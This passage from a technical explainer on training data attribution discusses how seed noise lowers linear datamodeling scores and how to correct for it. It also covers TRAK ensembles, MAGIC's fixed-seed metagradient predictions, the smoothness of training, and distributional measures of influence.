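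Both fine-tuned models have a much lower λ, possibly because they start from a fixed pretrained network. Kwok and colleagues found such networks far less sensitive to small changes. But λ is a ratio, so it would also be low if the choice of training data mattered more in these tasks, and the medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The ceilings in the table are approximate for two reasons. First, they apply to Pearson correlations, while the LDS uses ranks. If the quantities are normally distributed, the rank correlation is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation, and the CIFAR-10 ceilings become 0.46, 0.75 and 0.92. Second, λ varies from one test example to another. With one seed, the ceiling is 0.71 for an image with a λ of 1 and 0.30 for one with a λ of 10, so the ceiling on an average over 2,000 images may differ from the ceiling at the median λ.

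### How much of a low score is noise?

Published scores are well below these ceilings. Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 for their method TRAK with 20 networks. Vary and colleagues followed the same training setup, so their λ can be used to estimate roughly how much seed noise lowers this score. The correction multiplies 0.271 by √(1 + 3.43/5), which gives 0.35. Most of the gap between 0.271 and 1 therefore remains after the correction and must come from errors in TRAK's predictions, including those caused by the assumption that effects add up.

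Seed noise distorts comparisons between datasets more than comparisons between attribution methods on a single test example, where the factor √(1 + λ/R) is the same for every method. TRAK with 10 networks scores 0.416 on QNLI, compared with 0.271 on the other dataset. The same correction raises the QNLI score only to 0.42, because λ is so low there, so about half of the gap between the datasets was due to a difference in seed noise. The correction also removes one obstacle to comparing data attribution with component attribution, whose true values contain no retraining noise.

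On ImageNet, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found a peak LDS of about 0.21. They attribute such low values mainly to the limitations of current attribution methods and to the randomness of training, which they call an irreducible error. For noise alone to limit a perfect method to 0.21, λ/R would have to be about 22, more than six times the CIFAR-10 value with one seed. That seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out without a measured λ for ImageNet. For the LDS, the error from training randomness is reducible, since it shrinks as the number of seeds grows.

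### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Training more networks per subset raises the ceiling, but reaching 0.9 on CIFAR-10 takes 15 seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise, which requires only two seeds per subset. They calculate the variance of the output across each subset's R runs and average these variances over all subsets to estimate σ². They then calculate the variance of the R-run averages across subsets, which contains both signal and noise, and subtract σ²/R. The remainder estimates s², and using it in the correlation in place of the uncorrected variance removes the attenuation.

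For example, suppose an experimenter trains two networks per subset. The variance within subsets is 0.34, the variance of the two-run averages across subsets is 0.27, and the measured correlation is 0.30. Seed noise accounts for 0.34/2 = 0.17 of the 0.27, which leaves a signal variance of 0.10. The corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(0.27/0.10), or about 0.49.

The correction also changes how best to divide a fixed number of training runs between subsets and seeds. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces attenuation but leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues prove that with the best compromise, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds per subset, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many runs instead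 of eight.

They tested this by repeatedly drawing small samples from their banks and comparing the resulting scores with reference scores from held-out seeds. As the number of runs grew, the uncorrected scores levelled off where the attenuation formula predicts, while the corrected scores kept improving. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds substantially reduced a bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds. The reference scores were corrected too, so agreement with them mainly shows that the correction gives stable results. The levelling off of the uncorrected scores is better evidence that the formula is right.

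Comparing a new method with published results may require the conventional five-seed score, which is not corrected for seed noise. Vary and colleagues reconstruct this score from two seeds by estimating the noise-free correlation and dividing it by √(1 + λ/5). The reconstruction matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed evaluation with about 2 to 5 times fewer training runs. Using two seeds instead of five on the same subsets would cut the number of runs by a factor of 2.5, so in the best cases the reconstruction also needed fewer subsets.

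Using few subsets also lowers the score. With M subsets, the average error of the sample rank correlation is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the rank correlation over all possible subsets and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For weak correlations between normally distributed quantities, τ is about two thirds of ρ, so the score is too low by a fraction of about 1/(M + 1). That is 20% with four subsets and 1% with the usual 100. By comparison, seed noise would lower a perfect method's score by 23% on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. Vary and colleagues remove the bias from using few subsets by calculating both the rank correlation and Kendall's correlation. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the score from 32 subsets with this second correction was as accurate as the score from 96 without it.

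These corrections rest on several assumptions, most importantly that the runs use independent seeds. In the WikiText-2 bank, every subset used the same 20 seeds. A shared seed can raise or lower the outputs of all subsets together. This shift doesn't affect a correlation across subsets, so Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's mean before estimating the noise. Reusing seeds can still make the results of different subsets depend on each other, a case their proofs don't cover. The attribution method's seeds must also be independent of those used in retraining, because otherwise the noise in its predictions could be correlated with the noise in the outputs.

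The conversion from Pearson to rank correlation assumes a normal distribution, which holds only approximately. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006. Averaging over more seeds brought the outputs closer to a normal distribution on CIFAR-10 but moved them further away on WikiText-2.

The correction also becomes unreliable when noise dominates, because the estimated signal variance is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers and can be negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let this estimate fall below a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can therefore at most double a correlation, and some attenuation remains wherever λ/R is above 3. Finally, all the models are small, and none is a language model trained from scratch. Estimating λ for another model or dataset requires new training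 runs.

### Noise in the attribution method

An attribution method has randomness of its own, because it usually calculates its scores from a trained network, and a network with a different seed gives different scores. TRAK shows how this happens. For every training example and the test example, it takes the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights and compresses it with a random matrix to a few thousand numbers. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these compressed gradients, for which statisticians have a formula that approximates the effect of leaving out one example. With φ for the test example's compressed gradient, φᵢ for that of training example i, Φ for the matrix that stacks all the φᵢ as rows, and pᵢ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i, the score is

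φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

This is close to an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the curvature matrix H. Both the network and the compression matrix are random.

Park and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different random half of the data. They use an ensemble because training data can't explain differences between networks that come only from the seed. They average (1 − pᵢ) and the rest of the formula separately and then multiply the two averages, which is numerically more stable.

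The attenuation formula also applies to this noise. If c is the method's noise-to-signal ratio with one network, the noise that remains after averaging over E networks lowers the correlation by a factor of √(1 + c/E). On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.096 for TRAK with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. The first and last of these scores give a c of about 39, from which the formula predicts 0.205 for five networks. The experiments differed in some settings, so the close match may be partly luck, but the example shows how noisy a single network's scores can be.

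Averaging can work with only a few training runs. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. Much of the noise that averaging removes must therefore also vary between checkpoints of the same run.

Retraining noise is measurement error, so correcting for it gives a better estimate of how good the predictions already are. Method noise, however, makes the predictions themselves worse. A user who calculates scores from one network gets the noisy scores, so correcting for method noise would overstate their accuracy. Using a larger ensemble does improve the predictions.

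Vary and colleagues therefore use c only to forecast how well a larger ensemble would do. They estimate c from the differences between the scores of individual members. With most of the methods they tested, two members were enough to predict the noise-corrected LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and 0.005 on WikiText-2. Single-network TRAK on CIFAR-10 was so noisy that the forecast needed five members. A researcher can thus find out from a small ensemble whether a method is limited by its noise or would remain inaccurate however many networks it used.

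### Removing less than half of the data

All these values of λ come from subsets containing half the training data. Many practical questions involve removing much less data, and λ should then be higher because the signal is weaker. The following is derived from the CIFAR-10 value rather than measured.

Assume that each training example adds a fixed amount to the seed-averaged output, and let v be the variance of these amounts across the N examples. If a random subset keeps a share α of the data, the variance of the seed-averaged output from subset to subset is

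s² = α(1 − α)Nv.

At α = 0.5, α(1 − α) is 0.25. At α = 0.99, when only 1% of the data is missing, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. If the seed noise σ² stays the same, λ becomes about 25 times larger. For a ceiling of 0.9, R must be 0.81λ/0.19, or about 4.3λ.

| Share of CIFAR-10 removed | λ | Seeds per subset for a ceiling of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 15 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 41 |
| 1% (500 images) | 87 | 370 |
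| 0.1% (50 images) | 860 | 3,700 |
| One image | 43,000 | 180,000 |

The formula also gives the size of a typical leave-one-out effect, √v. With λ = 3.43, α = 0.5 and N = 50,000, it is about σ/207, or 0.005σ. By the rule R = 8σ²/δ², detecting an effect of this size at two standard errors requires about 340,000 runs with the image and as many without it. Scaling up the concrete experiment of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, which used different data, gave a similar estimate of several hundred thousand runs.

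Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The effect of one example usually shrinks as the training set grows, and a subset with 99% of the data is almost twice as large as one with half. If effects shrink in proportion to the size of the training set, the signal variance falls by another factor of about four, and λ for a 1% removal would be about 340 instead of 87. But networks trained on more data may also vary less between seeds, which would lower λ. Park and colleagues compared LDS values for TRAK on subsets with 50% and 75% of the data, and found that test examples with high scores at one size tended to have high scores at the other. By the formula, however, λ is only a third higher at 75% than at 50%, so their comparison is little evidence about 1% removals.

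Small removals are much easier to detect when the experimenter chooses examples whose effects have the same sign. A hundred effects of 0.01σ then add up to σ, whereas with random signs they mostly cancel and typically add up to only 0.1σ. Ilyas and colleagues used their datamodels to choose images whose effects would add up. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images, at most 0.5% of the data, made the retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. They also removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects. This correlation again pools different test images, and choosing the sets increases the signal variance, so it isn't comparable with an LDS measured on random halves.

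## Can one predict what training data did to one particular model?

Correcting the LDS for seed noise gives a fairer score to methods that predict average effects, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why one particular trained network gave a certain answer. In the invented cat example, the hundred pictures raised the margin by 1.2 with seed 1, which can't be inferred from the average effect of 0.4. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that such single-model effects are predictable, and in some settings their method, MAGIC, predicts them almost perfectly. But MAGIC works only when a small change to the data has a small and regular effect on the training run, which is often not the case in ordinary training.

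### The error that no method can remove

Let f be the output of one network trained on an altered dataset, f̄ the average of f over seeds, and f̂ a method's prediction. The prediction depends only on the dataset, so it is the same for every seed. Averaged over seeds, its squared error is

mean of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − f̄)² + mean of (f − f̄)².

Ilyas and Engstrom call (f̂ − f̄)² the reducible error, because a better method can lower it. They call the other term, the variance across seeds, irreducible, because no function of the dataset alone can predict it.

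The irreducible part can be very large. On CIFAR-10, the median λ is 3.43 when models are trained on random halves of the data, so seeds account for 77% of the variance in single-run outputs. When only 1% of the images are removed, the estimated λ is 87, which would raise the seeds' share to 99%.

If the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice are fixed, each dataset gives exactly one output, so f equals f̄ and the irreducible error is zero. The task doesn't become easier, because the method now also has to predict the particular way this run responds to the data, which previously counted as noise.

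### How MAGIC works

MAGIC builds on the loss multipliers introduced earlier, which are also called data weights. Since a multiplier can take any value between 1 (ordinary training) and 0 (removal), one can ask how fast the output changes as the multiplier of example i moves away from 1. Call this derivative gᵢ. MAGIC assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to 0, so its prediction for a set of removed examples is

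F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S′, ξ, 0) ≈ the sum of gᵢ over the removed examples.

Like the influence functions discussed earlier, this is a first-order approximation. But their usual formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, whereas MAGIC differentiates the updates that the training program actually made. It does this as follows:

1. Train the network with all random choices fixed, saving some of the intermediate states. A state consists of the network's weights and any running averages that the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) keeps.
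2. Calculate the derivative of the output with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one update. Calculate how the update depended on the multipliers of the examples in its batch, and combine this with the derivative from the previous step to get each example's contribution through that update.
4. Calculate how the update depended on the state before it, which gives the derivative of the output with respect to that earlier state.
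5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

A model with a single weight θ shows the arithmetic. Let θ start at 0 and train on two examples, one per update, with targets 1 and 2. The loss is half the squared distance between θ and the target, the step size is 0.5, and the output is the final θ. With multipliers w₁ and w₂, the first update moves θ to 0.5w₁, and the second moves it to

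0.5w₁ + w₂ − 0.25w₁w₂.

With both multipliers at 1, the output is 1.25. Working backwards through training, we first find that the second example contributes 0.75. The second update halves any earlier change in θ, so the first example's update of 0.5 contributes 0.25. Removing either example alone changes the output by exactly the predicted amount. Removing both lowers it by 1.25, while the prediction is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00. The missing 0.25 comes from the product w₁w₂, which a sum of separate effects can't represent. In a real network, such interactions make the predictions worse as the removed set grows.

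The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and storing all of them takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For 1,000 updates, it could save every hundredth state, rerun the last hundred updates while saving every tenth state, and then rerun the last ten while saving every state. It would hold about 30 states at a time and run the training about four times in total. The reruns have to reproduce the original run, which is another reason for fixing every random choice.

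In practice, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as one training run for each test example. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC, a method that approximates influence functions, take 20 to 100 times as long for one image, but hardly any longer for more images. By these figures, MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 test images, and it would take over 100 days to process all 10,000.

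Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this computation. A backward pass that starts from any weighted sum of the derivatives for many test examples returns the same weighted sum of their scores. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of these sums and estimates the individual scores from the results. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, it reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per image. Accurate single-model predictions for many test examples therefore still require a lot of computation.

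### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs, removed random sets of 1% of the images by setting their multipliers to zero, and retrained with everything else fixed. They predicted the loss on each of 50 test images and averaged the LDS. MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on about 270,000 instructions with answers, and predicted its loss on 32 exam-style questions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the baselines did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the baselines' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

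The scores fell as Chen and colleagues removed more data, up to 20%. They used 500 test examples and 300 retrained networks for each removal size, and repeated the experiment with different fixed seeds. On CIFAR-10, the average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal sizes. The straight-line approximation thus holds over a wider range in this fine-tuning experiment than in training from scratch.

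Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC near-optimal among linear predictors because it is almost exact for small removals. This reasoning doesn't extend to large removals, because MAGIC uses the slope at the full dataset. If the output curves away from the line with that slope, another line could better fit the results of removing 20% of the data. One could find that line by regression, as with datamodels, but this would take many training runs with the same seed.

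### Why 0.96 is not comparable with an ordinary LDS

TRAK's score of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 came from random halves of the data, with the margin as the output and an average over five seeds. MAGIC's 0.96 came from 1% removals, with the loss as the output and one fixed seed. Correcting the TRAK score for attenuation wouldn't make the two scores comparable, because the methods predicted different quantities.

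The output after training on S′ with seed ξ can be written as μ(S′) + d(S′, ξ), where μ is the average over seeds and d is this run's deviation from that average. Averaging outputs over independent seeds shrinks d, so the score of a perfect predictor of μ approaches 1. With a fixed seed, d stays at full size, so even a perfect predictor of μ would score below 1. But d is also repeatable when the seed is fixed, so MAGIC can predict it by following the run, which a method designed to predict μ cannot do.

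The more the effects of the data differ between seeds, the less accurately their average predicts the effects in one run. Suppose each example's effect in one run is its average effect plus an independent deviation, and the effects in two runs have a correlation of r. A perfect predictor of the average effects then has a correlation of √r with the effects in any one run. Chen and colleagues prove that two sums over random subsets have the same correlation as the underlying scores, so the correlation is also √r for random subsets when effects add up.

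Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, compared MAGIC's scores for the same training texts across runs of a small language model with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found correlations of at most 0.09. If r were also 0.09 on CIFAR-10, a perfect predictor of average effects would score 0.30 on fixed-seed ground truth, not far above the baselines' 0.25. Nobody has reported r for the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the baselines may have predicted average effects poorly too.

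The baselines were also not designed for this test. TRAK predicts averages over seeds, and EK-FAC approximates an influence function around a trained network without following the path training took. The appendix to the MAGIC paper outlines both methods but doesn't give the size of TRAK's ensemble or the other settings. On Gemma-2B, the choice of target seems less likely to explain the baselines' complete failure, since seed noise was relatively small in the fine-tuned models that Vary and colleagues measured.

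A more direct comparison would average MAGIC's predictions over many seeds and test them against seed-averaged outputs, alongside predictions from a TRAK ensemble that uses the same amount of compute. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the averaging but don't run this test.

### What counts as the same run with different data?

There are several ways to decide which run on the smaller dataset corresponds to the original run. One can keep the original batches minus the deleted examples, move later examples forward to fill the gaps, or reshuffle the data. Each rule gives a repeatable answer, but the answers can differ.

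In the one-weight model, the effect of removing an example can depend on the order of the data. Removing the example with target 1 lowers the output by 0.25 if that example comes first, but has no effect if it comes second, because θ has already reached 1. A rule that changes the order of the data therefore changes the effect it is supposed to measure.

Even a multiplier of zero differs slightly from deleting the image. MAGIC's updates add up the gradients in a batch, so if 10 of 1,000 images have a multiplier of zero, the update is roughly 1% smaller, as if the step size were slightly lower. Networks like the ResNet-9 often use batch normalization, which rescales signals by their mean and spread over the batch. Unless the program leaves images with a multiplier of zero out of that calculation, they can still affect how the network processes the others. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen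 and colleagues compare zero multipliers with actual deletion, so their scores support predictions only about zero multipliers.

This limits how well the answer shows what a model would have been like if certain photographs had never been collected. Without them, the training program would probably have shuffled the data differently, and many outputs would have been possible. MAGIC predicts the output if the shuffle stays the same. That is a reasonable way to isolate the photographs' effect, but it would be more convincing if other ways of removing them gave similar results.

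*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove the effect of one interaction when a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Replay trains the altered model on the same later data, while recollection lets the altered model act again and gather new data. The paper gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that in general no amount of information from replays can determine the effect under recollection. The two effects can differ even with a fixed random number generator, since a changed model can write a different response from the same random numbers.

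### Training has to be smooth

MAGIC's straight line is useful only if training is smooth in the multipliers, meaning that the derivatives change little when the multipliers change a little. Lowering a multiplier by 0.02 should then have about twice the effect of lowering it by 0.01. If the output instead jumps up and down as the multiplier changes, the derivative at 1 is almost no help in predicting the output at 0. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that in this case no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict well, however it calculates them.

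Standard training is often not smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, many of the derivatives were infinite. They devised a test for smoothness that takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. They check whether each network weight moves in the same direction in both steps, counting weights that move further more heavily. On CIFAR-10, training was smoother by this test when networks were wider, applied batch normalization before the nonlinear functions rather than after them, and scaled down their final outputs. Batch size also affected smoothness. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

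MAGIC's CIFAR-10 networks had several of these features, including a heavily scaled-down final layer and batches of 1,000 images. This helps explain their high scores, even though Jordan found that changing one weight by a thousandth altered the final answers about as much as a new seed. If these networks had been that sensitive, removing 500 images would have changed their outputs in ways that no sum of scores could predict. But it also means that the results come from networks trained to be easy to attribute. Chen and colleagues' networks had an average accuracy of 89.9%, while Jordan's had 94.4%, although the training recipes may differ in other ways.

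Another way to make training smooth is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the resulting network as the fixed starting point. Ilyas and Engstrom found that this was enough, which fits the evidence from Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. The scores then leave out any effect the data had during those first updates.

Attribution is harder for long training runs. Lee and colleagues trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tried to attribute a complete run of 30,518 updates in a model with 86 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 run in the MAGIC paper has 600 updates. During the backward pass, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per update, and so by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold values above about 3 × 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the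 derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. With 12 retrained networks per seed, neither LDS is distinguishable from zero, but the test could also have missed a moderate correlation.

Attributing short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters and attributed only the next 100 updates. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for all four stretches and at least 0.99 for three of them. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 updates gave an LDS of −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause. Making training smoother by damping the optimizer more strongly didn't solve the problem, because the smaller model then solved none of 200 arithmetic problems, down from 189.

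In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a method that also follows the training run but approximates its curvature. They measured the true effects by leaving one example out of a single update and continuing with the original batches. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects fell from 0.79 with a step size of 0.00001 to 0.21 with a step size of 0.001. Predictions were also better for examples near the end of training, when errors had fewer updates left to build up. Irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic contributed relatively little to the total error.

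### From single models to the training algorithm

Averaging single-model predictions over seeds gives the average effect, but one can't recover the effect on a single network from that average. Accurate averages may need many runs. If effects in different runs have a correlation of r, the average over E runs has a correlation of √(Er/(1 + (E − 1)r)) with the true average effects, even when every single-model prediction is perfect. With r = 0.09, the highest value that Lee and colleagues found, one run gives a correlation of 0.30, and reaching 0.9 takes about 43 runs. Each run takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training, so a single test example would require the compute of about 130 to 215 training runs. With r = 0.01, reaching 0.9 would take over 400 runs.

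Patterns across groups of examples can be more stable than the rankings of individual examples. Lee and colleagues found that worked arithmetic problems and simple sums appeared among the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful texts 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. Such patterns recurred across seeds and training settings, although the individual texts with extreme scores were mostly different. A single run may therefore show which kinds of data a training algorithm is sensitive to, even if it can't show which examples would matter in the next run.

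### Other questions about one trained model

Influence functions also start from one trained network, but they don't predict what retraining it would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reasons in several kinds of network and found three main ones:

- Influence functions describe small movements away from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from random weights and may end somewhere else entirely.
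- Practical versions add a constant, called damping, to the curvature matrix so that they can invert it. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- Training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Continuing it without one example would also change the network simply because it trained for longer, and influence functions leave this out.

Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response. Starting from a trained network with weights θˢ, it is the set of weights θ that minimizes

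D(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − (1/N) × (loss on the removed example),

where D(θ) measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained network, and λ′ is the damping constant. In other words, the network gets worse at the removed example while keeping its weights and its other predictions almost unchanged. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models.

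Influence functions matched this response closely. For most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the three differences from retraining. This offers a third position in the dispute over whether influence functions fail in deep learning, which is that they accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues point out that the response can help find mislabelled or influential examples. But it doesn't predict the result of training on any other dataset, so it can't replace the single-model effect for someone who wants to know what would have happened without an example.

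*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit for one run among its training examples. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a player's average contribution to a team's result over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and the result is the change in test loss from one update. An example's score is the sum of its values over all updates. Each update starts from the weights the actual run had reached, so the scores omit how an early example changes the effect of later updates, which MAGIC's backward pass includes.

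Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that when only the finished network is available, one can't find out how much a training example contributed to it, but can still measure how sensitive the network is to that example. They train the finished network further, once on the full dataset and once without the example, and subtract one set of outputs from the other to remove the effect of longer training. They average the results over different data orders, so the starting network is fixed but the further training varies. An example could have been essential early in training and still score close to zero, if the network keeps what it learned without further training on it.

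Simple scores based on the dot product of two gradients approximated the results of further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the simple scores were at their best.

| Target | What changes | What stays fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-seed retraining (MAGIC) | The removed examples' multipliers, throughout training | Initial weights, batches and all other random choices | Nothing |
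| Leaving an example out of one update | One example in one batch | The run up to that update, and all later batches | Nothing |
| Proximal response | The loss on one example counts against the network | The trained network, as the point to stay close to | Nothing |
| In-run Data Shapley | Which examples take part in an update | The weights before each update, and the batches | Combinations of the other examples in the batch |
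| Further training | One example is missing from the extra training | The finished network, as the starting point | Random choices in the extra training |

Access determines which of these someone can measure. MAGIC requires the training data, the exact training program and its random choices, and enough compute to rerun the training. Usually only the developer has all of these. Someone with only the finished weights and the training data can still calculate the proximal response or train the network further. Many published models come without their training data, so none of these methods can be fully applied to them.

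## When does the average over seeds hide an effect of the data?

Two training examples can have the same average effect across seeds but affect individual runs differently. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful examples, here called A and B. Removing A raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine, so the average effect is also 0.1 points. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove A, because removing B would probably achieve nothing, but someone who plans to train many networks and keep the best should remove B.

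### Influence as a difference between distributions

Distributional training data attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduced, can tell A and B apart. Let X be the output of a network trained on the full dataset with a random seed, and Y the output of one trained without a particular example. The example's influence is then any chosen measure of the difference between the distribution of X and the distribution of Y. They name three:

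- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), which is the average data effect.
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X). It is positive if the networks disagree more without the example.
- Wasserstein influence is W₂(X, Y), a distance between the two whole distributions. When the output is a single number, one can estimate it by training equally many networks on each side, sorting both lists of outputs, and pairing lowest with lowest and highest with highest. The root mean square of the gaps is the estimate.

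If accuracy didn't vary between runs for any other reason, A and B would have these values, in percentage points (squared for the variance):

| | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Example B | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The squared Wasserstein distance equals the squared difference in means plus the squared distance that remains after shifting both distributions to the same mean. Wasserstein influence is therefore at least as large as the size of the mean influence, and the two are equal when removing the example only shifts the distribution. For two normal distributions, the second term is the squared difference between their standard deviations.

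That is almost the case in the invented cat example. The sorted margins are 1.1, 2.0 and 2.6 with the hundred pictures, and 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3 without them. The Wasserstein influence is 0.42, barely above the mean influence of 0.4, and the variance is 0.38 with or without the pictures. Yet the effects on the three networks ranged from −0.3 to 1.2. Distributional influence can't replace single-model effects, because sorting the margins discards which seed gave which output. If removing some data only swapped the outputs of two seeds, the mean influence, the Wasserstein influence and the change in variance would all be zero, even though both networks had changed.

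### Examples that change the spread more than the mean

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the difference in a small regression problem, where networks fit a curve to artificial data and the output is the curve's height at a test point. Removing the point x₃₀ shifts the mean output the most. Removing x₃₁ shifts the mean only modestly but has the largest Wasserstein influence, because the retrained curves then vary much more at the test point. A ranking by mean influence would put x₃₁ below x₃₀ and miss this increase in variation.

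They found similar cases in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They searched for training images whose removal would change the variance of an output a lot but its mean only a little. Retraining without those images had the predicted effect. Since they selected the images for this property, the experiment shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

For an image generator trained on artworks, the mean, Wasserstein and fixed-seed measures each ranked different training images as the most influential. But a difference between rankings doesn't show which one is right, or how much of the difference comes from noise in the estimates.

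### Shifting each network by its own response

To avoid retraining for every removed example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the new distribution from networks that they have already trained:

1. Train several networks on the full dataset with different seeds.
2. For each network, calculate the response, which is the rate at which the final weights move as the example's weight in the loss falls.
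3. Divide the response by the number of training examples, N, and use it to estimate how far the network's output would move if the example were absent.
4. Compare the original outputs with the shifted ones, using any of the three measures.

One can calculate the response during training. It starts at zero. If r is the response before an update, η the step size, B the batch size and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on the batch, the response after the update is

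(I − ηH)r + (η/B)∇ℓₖ,

where I is the identity matrix and the last term, which contains the gradient of the removed example's loss, appears only if that example is in the batch. The calculation needs no stored states from earlier in the run. It follows one example, or one group of examples, forwards through training and gives the effect on any output. MAGIC's backward pass does the opposite, following one output and giving the effect of every example.

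Each network needs its own shift because equal shifts would change only the mean. If y stands for the outputs and s for the shifts, the predicted variance is

Var(y) + 2Cov(y, s) + Var(s).

Suppose three networks have outputs of 1, 2 and 3, and their shifts are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The mean stays at 2, but the variance rises from 0.67 to 0.96. A method that averaged the shifts before applying them would predict no change.

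Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a fixed group of examples from the concrete dataset and predicted the outputs of networks retrained without them. The predicted outputs were closer to the retrained networks' outputs than the original outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

They also argue that local methods such as influence functions predict distributions better than they predict individual runs. If removing data sends a run to very different weights, a small shift of the original network won't predict the result. The predicted distribution can still be accurate if other runs replace those that leave each region, so that each region ends up with about the same share of runs as before.

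Their main practical evidence comes from removing harmful images from CIFAR-10. For each of ten seeds, they trained a Swin transformer (an image classifier), removed 5,000 images and retrained with the same seed. They removed either the images that looked most harmful to that seed's own network or those that looked most harmful on average over all ten. Both methods improved test accuracy over training on all the data, and the second improved it more on average.

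This supports averaging influence functions over seeds, but it doesn't test variance or Wasserstein influence, because the images were chosen using only the mean. The gain may also come from reduced noise. Averaging makes scores more reliable, as it does in TRAK's ensembles, so the averaged list could be better even for a single seed. MAGIC's scores show that predictions for a fixed seed can be accurate.

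### What the two theorems assume

Influence functions take less computation than following the response through every update. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions for using influence functions in step 2. Unlike the usual derivation, neither theorem requires the loss to have a single minimum.

One theorem concerns runs of stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure with random batches, that settle at a local minimum. It states that the response converges to the influence function calculated at that minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. Different seeds can reach different minima, and each network then has its own influence function. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

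- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and the response stay bounded during training.
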